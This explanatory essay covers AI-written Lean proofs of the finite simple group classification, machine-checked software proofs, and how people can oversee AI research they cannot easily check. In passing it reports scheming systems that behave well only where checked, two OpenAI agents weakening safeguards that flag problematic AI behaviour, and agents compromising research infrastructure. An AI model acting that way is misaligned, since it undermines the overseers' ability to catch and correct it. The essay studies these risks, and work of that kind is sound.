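In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which cannot be broken down further. The original proof that the known list of finite simple groups is complete runs to roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

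In a 2024 Lean community discussion, one participant called it hopeless to ask people to translate the proof of the Enormous Theorem into Lean and suggested it as a challenge for AI. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians did it in 24 days by directing dozens of AI agents. The result has 43.1 million lines. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 1,500 days.

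*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a proof made up of 2.05 million declarations, which are definitions, theorems and similar items. If 0.01% of them contained an unnoticed error, there would be about 205 errors, and one could be enough to ruin the proof. Unnoticed errors would therefore limit how long the process could be, but Lean's kernel removes that limit by checking every step. This also lets one agent build on another's theorem without checking its proof. People still chose the goal and gave the agents an initial plan.

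The work also tested how reliable human checking had been. Most of the problems Axiom found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Mathematicians had trusted its proof, but Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. Axiom proved it a different way.

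### What people still have to read

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. For the classification of finite simple groups, the formal statement is short. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gave it in Lean years before anyone had a formal proof. According to the statement, a finite simple group must be a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a group of Lie type, or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

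A reader also has to check the definitions behind these terms. If someone mistakenly defined "simple" so strictly that no finite group qualified, the theorem would be true only because it applied to nothing. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and the result would be worthless. The same would happen if "sporadic" were defined so loosely that it included every group. A long proof does not rule out such mistakes, since an agent may prove a trivial statement in a needlessly complicated way.

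A proof's assumptions need checking too. Van Doorn's slides include an axiom called "omitted", which proves any statement. It was a convenient way to state theorems openly without proving them, but a real proof must not depend on it. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, so this check takes little time. When Anthropic announced that Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard confirmed that the 13-million-line proof assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

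Definitions take more expertise to check. Van Doorn's slides describe most of the sporadic groups by generators and equations, and a wrong symbol in an equation could describe a different group. One way to gain confidence in a definition is to prove that it has properties the right one should have. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives any other number is wrong. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight infinite families of simple groups and 15 of the sporadic ones, and proves that they are simple and how many elements each has. Höhn's project is separate from Axiom's, so its results support Axiom's statement only where the definitions agree.

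People who want only one theorem can ignore the statements of the intermediate ones, because a misstated step may be useless but cannot make the kernel accept a false conclusion. They have more statements to check in a library that others will build on. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presented a version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines. Anyone who uses a theorem from it relies on that theorem meaning what its name suggests. Axiom links the declarations to the matching passages in the original text, so a mathematician can compare the two.

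### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The same method can show that a program has a particular property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and while writing them Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

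The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass generated inputs to the library. Fuzzing can find crashes but can rarely rule them out. Sumner's team ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times, enough to try every possible four-byte input but less than a tenth of all five-byte inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover every input smaller than 64 MB.

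Claude proved these properties for the compiled code, the instructions that the processor carries out, so it would also have found a fault introduced by the compiler. But the proofs rely on a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system. If a real machine behaves differently from the model, the guarantee may not hold. The proofs also cover only what the 239 entry points do, so a program that uses a library in another way could still crash it.

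Within those limits, the proofs show only that a program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A file-compression library could satisfy this and still return the wrong data every time. Such a proof therefore gives an operator strong evidence that attackers can't exploit memory errors, but almost none that files won't be corrupted.

Claude could prove more about a program if someone specified more of what the program should do. One sentence is enough to say that a program must never crash, but a full specification is hard to write. The closest thing to a full description of what Bun should do is its test suite, which had more than a million assertions but did not cover the behaviour behind 19 faults.

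## Delegating research whose results people cannot easily check

Claude could prove that a software library never crashes because someone had stated that requirement exactly. Researchers often can't say in advance what a good result would look like. Their projects also link many decisions, from picking a question and designing an experiment to writing the code, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. A badly chosen question can waste months without producing an error message. A system that made all these decisions would run a larger process than BCOOLER or the agents that translated Bun, and its operator would have less to check its work against.

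### Supervising the steps instead of the result

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from Ought (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), proposes using process-based AI systems for research whose results are hard to check. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust the whole system until its final results improve, as in deep RL. A process-based system consists of steps that people understand and give feedback on individually, and they trust the result because the steps make sense. Engineers likewise expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, even though nobody had launched one before.

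Outcome-based training suits tasks with quick, measurable results. A video site can measure within minutes whether a recommendation kept someone watching, and it can collect millions of these results. A forecast of a vaccine's effects over 30 years produces one result, 30 years later. A government that adopts a policy never finds out what would have happened without it. To train a system on long-term forecasts or policy decisions, developers need a substitute for the real outcome, such as how convincing readers find a forecast, and the system may learn to make convincing forecasts instead of accurate ones.

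One of the essay's examples is an adviser on business decisions. Suppose a company launches ten products a year, and an outcome-based adviser learns from each product's profit over three years. After ten years it would have complete results for about 70 launches, far fewer than RL usually needs, and the oldest results would come from a market that may no longer exist.

A process-based adviser would show its steps. It might estimate 40,000 buyers a year, a margin of $15 on each sale and a development cost of $1 million, for a three-year profit of 40,000 × 15 × 3 − 1,000,000 = $800,000. A supervisor notices that the number of buyers comes from a survey of existing customers and halves the estimate. The forecast is now a loss of $100,000, so the company drops the product. The adviser gets this correction within a day, even though nobody will know how the product would have sold.

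Ought also describes a mix of the two methods that uses predicted long-term results only to choose between actions that look about equally good to a supervisor.

If the supervisor was wrong to halve the estimate, the adviser learns the supervisor's mistake. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole work much better than the structured ones they replaced. They expect constant pressure to tune the parts of any system for its overall results, after which the parts no longer have a meaning of their own. Today's developers of software agents also mostly reward results.

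### Judging the work and judging its source

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) asks how people could evaluate AI systems that research how to make AI behave as people intend. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims, or look at the professors' reputations and the peer review. Carlsmith uses "process" to mean whoever or whatever did the work, including how developers trained it, while Ought's essay uses the word to mean the steps of the work.

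The strength of evidence about a piece of work often depends on what is known about its source. In Carlsmith's example, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be very weak evidence. Similarly, a code reviewer may catch honest mistakes but miss faults that a programmer hid on purpose. A manager can still rely on the review if there are other reasons to think the programmer is honest. Researchers usually have such reasons to trust human colleagues, but they have fewer reasons to trust an AI system.

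People can gather some evidence about whether to trust work they cannot check by testing how a system's behaviour carries over to harder tasks. Suppose they can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2, and if it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. The test is only as good as its resemblance to the real case. It fails completely if the system is "scheming", meaning that it deliberately misleads people to gain power, because such a system could behave well wherever people can check.

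People can also use AI to help evaluate an output, for instance by splitting it into small pieces or by having two systems debate its merits. Carlsmith is unsure how much this can help. A huge team of untrained online workers probably could not judge new work in string theory, even with the work split up and AI systems debating it.

### Why some alignment research is harder to judge than physics

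Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They check whether a measured quantity improved | Reducing a language model's prediction error |
| "Normal science" | They use experiments, data and mathematics | Physics, biology, testing whether audits can find a model's hidden objectives |
| "Conceptual research" | They think and argue about it | Philosophy, predicting the distant future, planning an overall strategy for AI safety |

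These categories don't depend on how original the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it with mathematics and observations.

Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith thinks it is in some ways easier to evaluate than biology, because researchers can look inside a model and repeat experiments quickly. But some of it is conceptual. A safety case, for example, is an argument that a particular system will not cause a catastrophe, and researchers cannot test that claim by letting a catastrophe happen. People have a poor record of settling such questions by reasoning alone. Alignment researchers also disagree about which work in their field is good, so it is unclear whose standards an AI doing this research should meet.

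Mistakes in safety research may also do more harm than mistakes in other fields. A company can try again after a bad idea ruins a training run, but it may not get a second attempt if a safety case contains a serious flaw.

Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. AI systems could first automate experimental work, then use that work to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. For instance, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether those people catch more errors with an AI system's help. Because somebody would already know about the planted errors, the results would be weaker evidence about errors nobody has thought of.

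### Whether people refuse work they cannot check

People often delegate work to others even when they cannot evaluate it. Few patients can judge a surgeon's technique, and Tapestry's stock allocators accepted forecasts they could not question, partly because respected colleagues had tested the model. They relied on evidence about the source of the work. People probably hold back when they can evaluate neither the work nor its source.

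What AI companies do partly fits this pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. Very little of the text its coding agents produced was high-level planning. That share probably understates the agents' influence on plans, because a single sentence such as "drop this approach" can redirect months of work.

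Delegation is also growing quickly. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

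Interviewees at OpenAI complained about the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and people can measure its error to see whether an idea worked. Agents therefore seem to have begun contributing ideas in an area where people can check them.

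One reply to the claim is that checking is often easier than doing. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying one prime after another takes 23 divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking an agent's attempt takes a fraction c of that, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Someone who checks every attempt and redoes the failed ones spends an average of

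cT + (1 − p)T

hours on the task. This is less than T whenever c is smaller than p. With an agent that succeeds 46% of the time, delegating a three-hour task saves time if the check takes less than about 83 minutes.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows that an automatic check can miss many. The grader for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, passed many repairs that the software's maintainers would not have accepted. METR treats this as a warning against taking scores at face value, not as evidence of a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Delegating a 30-year forecast and checking it carefully may save little time, because the checker has to look for everything the forecast left out.

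Another reply is that most failures are eventually discovered. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others the same day. This was a favourable case for finding errors, because whether a sign is wrong does not depend on who checks it, and the manuscripts were public.

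The damage a failure does depends on how much work builds on it before anyone notices. If agents make 1,000 decisions a day, a fault noticed after one day can affect 1,000 decisions, and one noticed after three months can affect about 90,000. Some failures also make later ones harder to notice. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an incident in which two of OpenAI's internal agents weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI did find out, which suggests that such failures can be caught, but nobody can count the ones that remain undiscovered.

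### What OpenAI's agents completed

OpenAI published new figures on 18 November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes gives its estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

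Agents scored lower on serving code than on monitoring runs, and their ability seems a better explanation for this than how easily people can check the results. Engineers can measure whether serving code gives correct answers and how fast it runs, while a problem that a monitoring agent misses may stay hidden for some time. If agents did best where people can check the results, serving code should have scored higher. A monitoring agent can look for familiar signs of trouble, whereas serving code has to work efficiently with a lot of other software and hardware. The tasks may also have differed in length.

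But easier checking can also lower the recorded success rate, because it exposes more failures. If agents succeed at 60% of both types of task, but people notice every failure in serving code and only half of the failures in monitoring, the recorded rates will be 60% and 80%. Part of the gap in the actual data could arise this way even if agents are no better at monitoring.

It is also hard to separate how well a model does a task from how easily people can check the result, because developers can use RL to train a model only on what they can reward. Models therefore get more practice at tasks with clear results. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) attributes the optimism of researchers at AI companies to massive gains in engineering and infrastructure, and expects these gains to make good ideas more valuable. The low score for serving code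 does not fully fit this pattern, since it is an engineering task with measurable results.

OpenAI's way of measuring success makes it difficult to study the tasks that are hardest to judge. In its September report, an AI classifier decided whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose true outcome it could not determine. If 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 40 remain uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the real rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The November comparison used an updated method, so the size of this problem may have changed.

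OpenAI cautions that the doubling since March may also partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers give to agents. Suppose agents succeeded at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in both months. If the share of easy tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large shift in seven months is unlikely, so better agents probably account for much of the increase.

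Outside evidence also points to real progress. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The gains may not extend to research with vaguer goals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

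OpenAI's success rates all exclude the tasks that researchers kept for themselves, so they cannot show whether there is a trust gap. A better test would give agents a random sample of all research tasks, including those researchers would normally keep. Experts would then judge the results without knowing who produced them, and record how long each judgment took. If agents did well on tasks that researchers had been unwilling to delegate, some of that reluctance would be part of the trust gap.

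Computing power may limit research at OpenAI more than a lack of trust does. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the November charts as showing that researchers' use of agents rose by about 900% from July while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. One person's reading of a chart is weak evidence, but it fits OpenAI's statement in September that computing power also limits progress. If the computers are already busy, trusting agents more would not lead to many more experiments.

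### When rivals stop asking for approval

A company may drop a check it considers useful because its competitors have dropped theirs. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act will outcompete systems that only give advice. Systems that act do not have to wait for a person, and they can become more intelligent by choosing which data to collect and how to use their computing power.

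Suppose an agent needs two hours to run an experiment. If a person approves the next one each morning, the agent runs one a day. Without approval, it runs 12. Even if half of these are worthless, the company gets six useful experiments a day, while a rival that requires approval gets at most one. If Gwern is right, human approval limits the size of a process only as long as every serious competitor chooses to require it.

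Competition favours requiring approval, however, if mistakes do serious damage to the company that makes them. If one unapproved experiment in 100 destroyed three months of work, the faster company would lose that much about every eight days and soon fall behind. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest where mistakes do little damage, come to light late, or mainly harm other people. A company can also reduce the time lost to checking. Carlsmith suggests letting automated research continue while people evaluate it, and interrupting it only when they find a problem.

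OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 gives some support to both sides. It was willing to accept a delay in July, when it paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible computer security risks. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra in the RL workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. If work can move this easily between models in one company, it may also move from a cautious company to a less cautious one.

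A rule that binds every competitor would prevent this, as aviation rules do for airlines. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in November he suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, might help rivals coordinate a slowdown. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Companies could compare perplexity more easily than their rules for approving agents' work, but two companies with equally good models might still delegate very different amounts of work to them.
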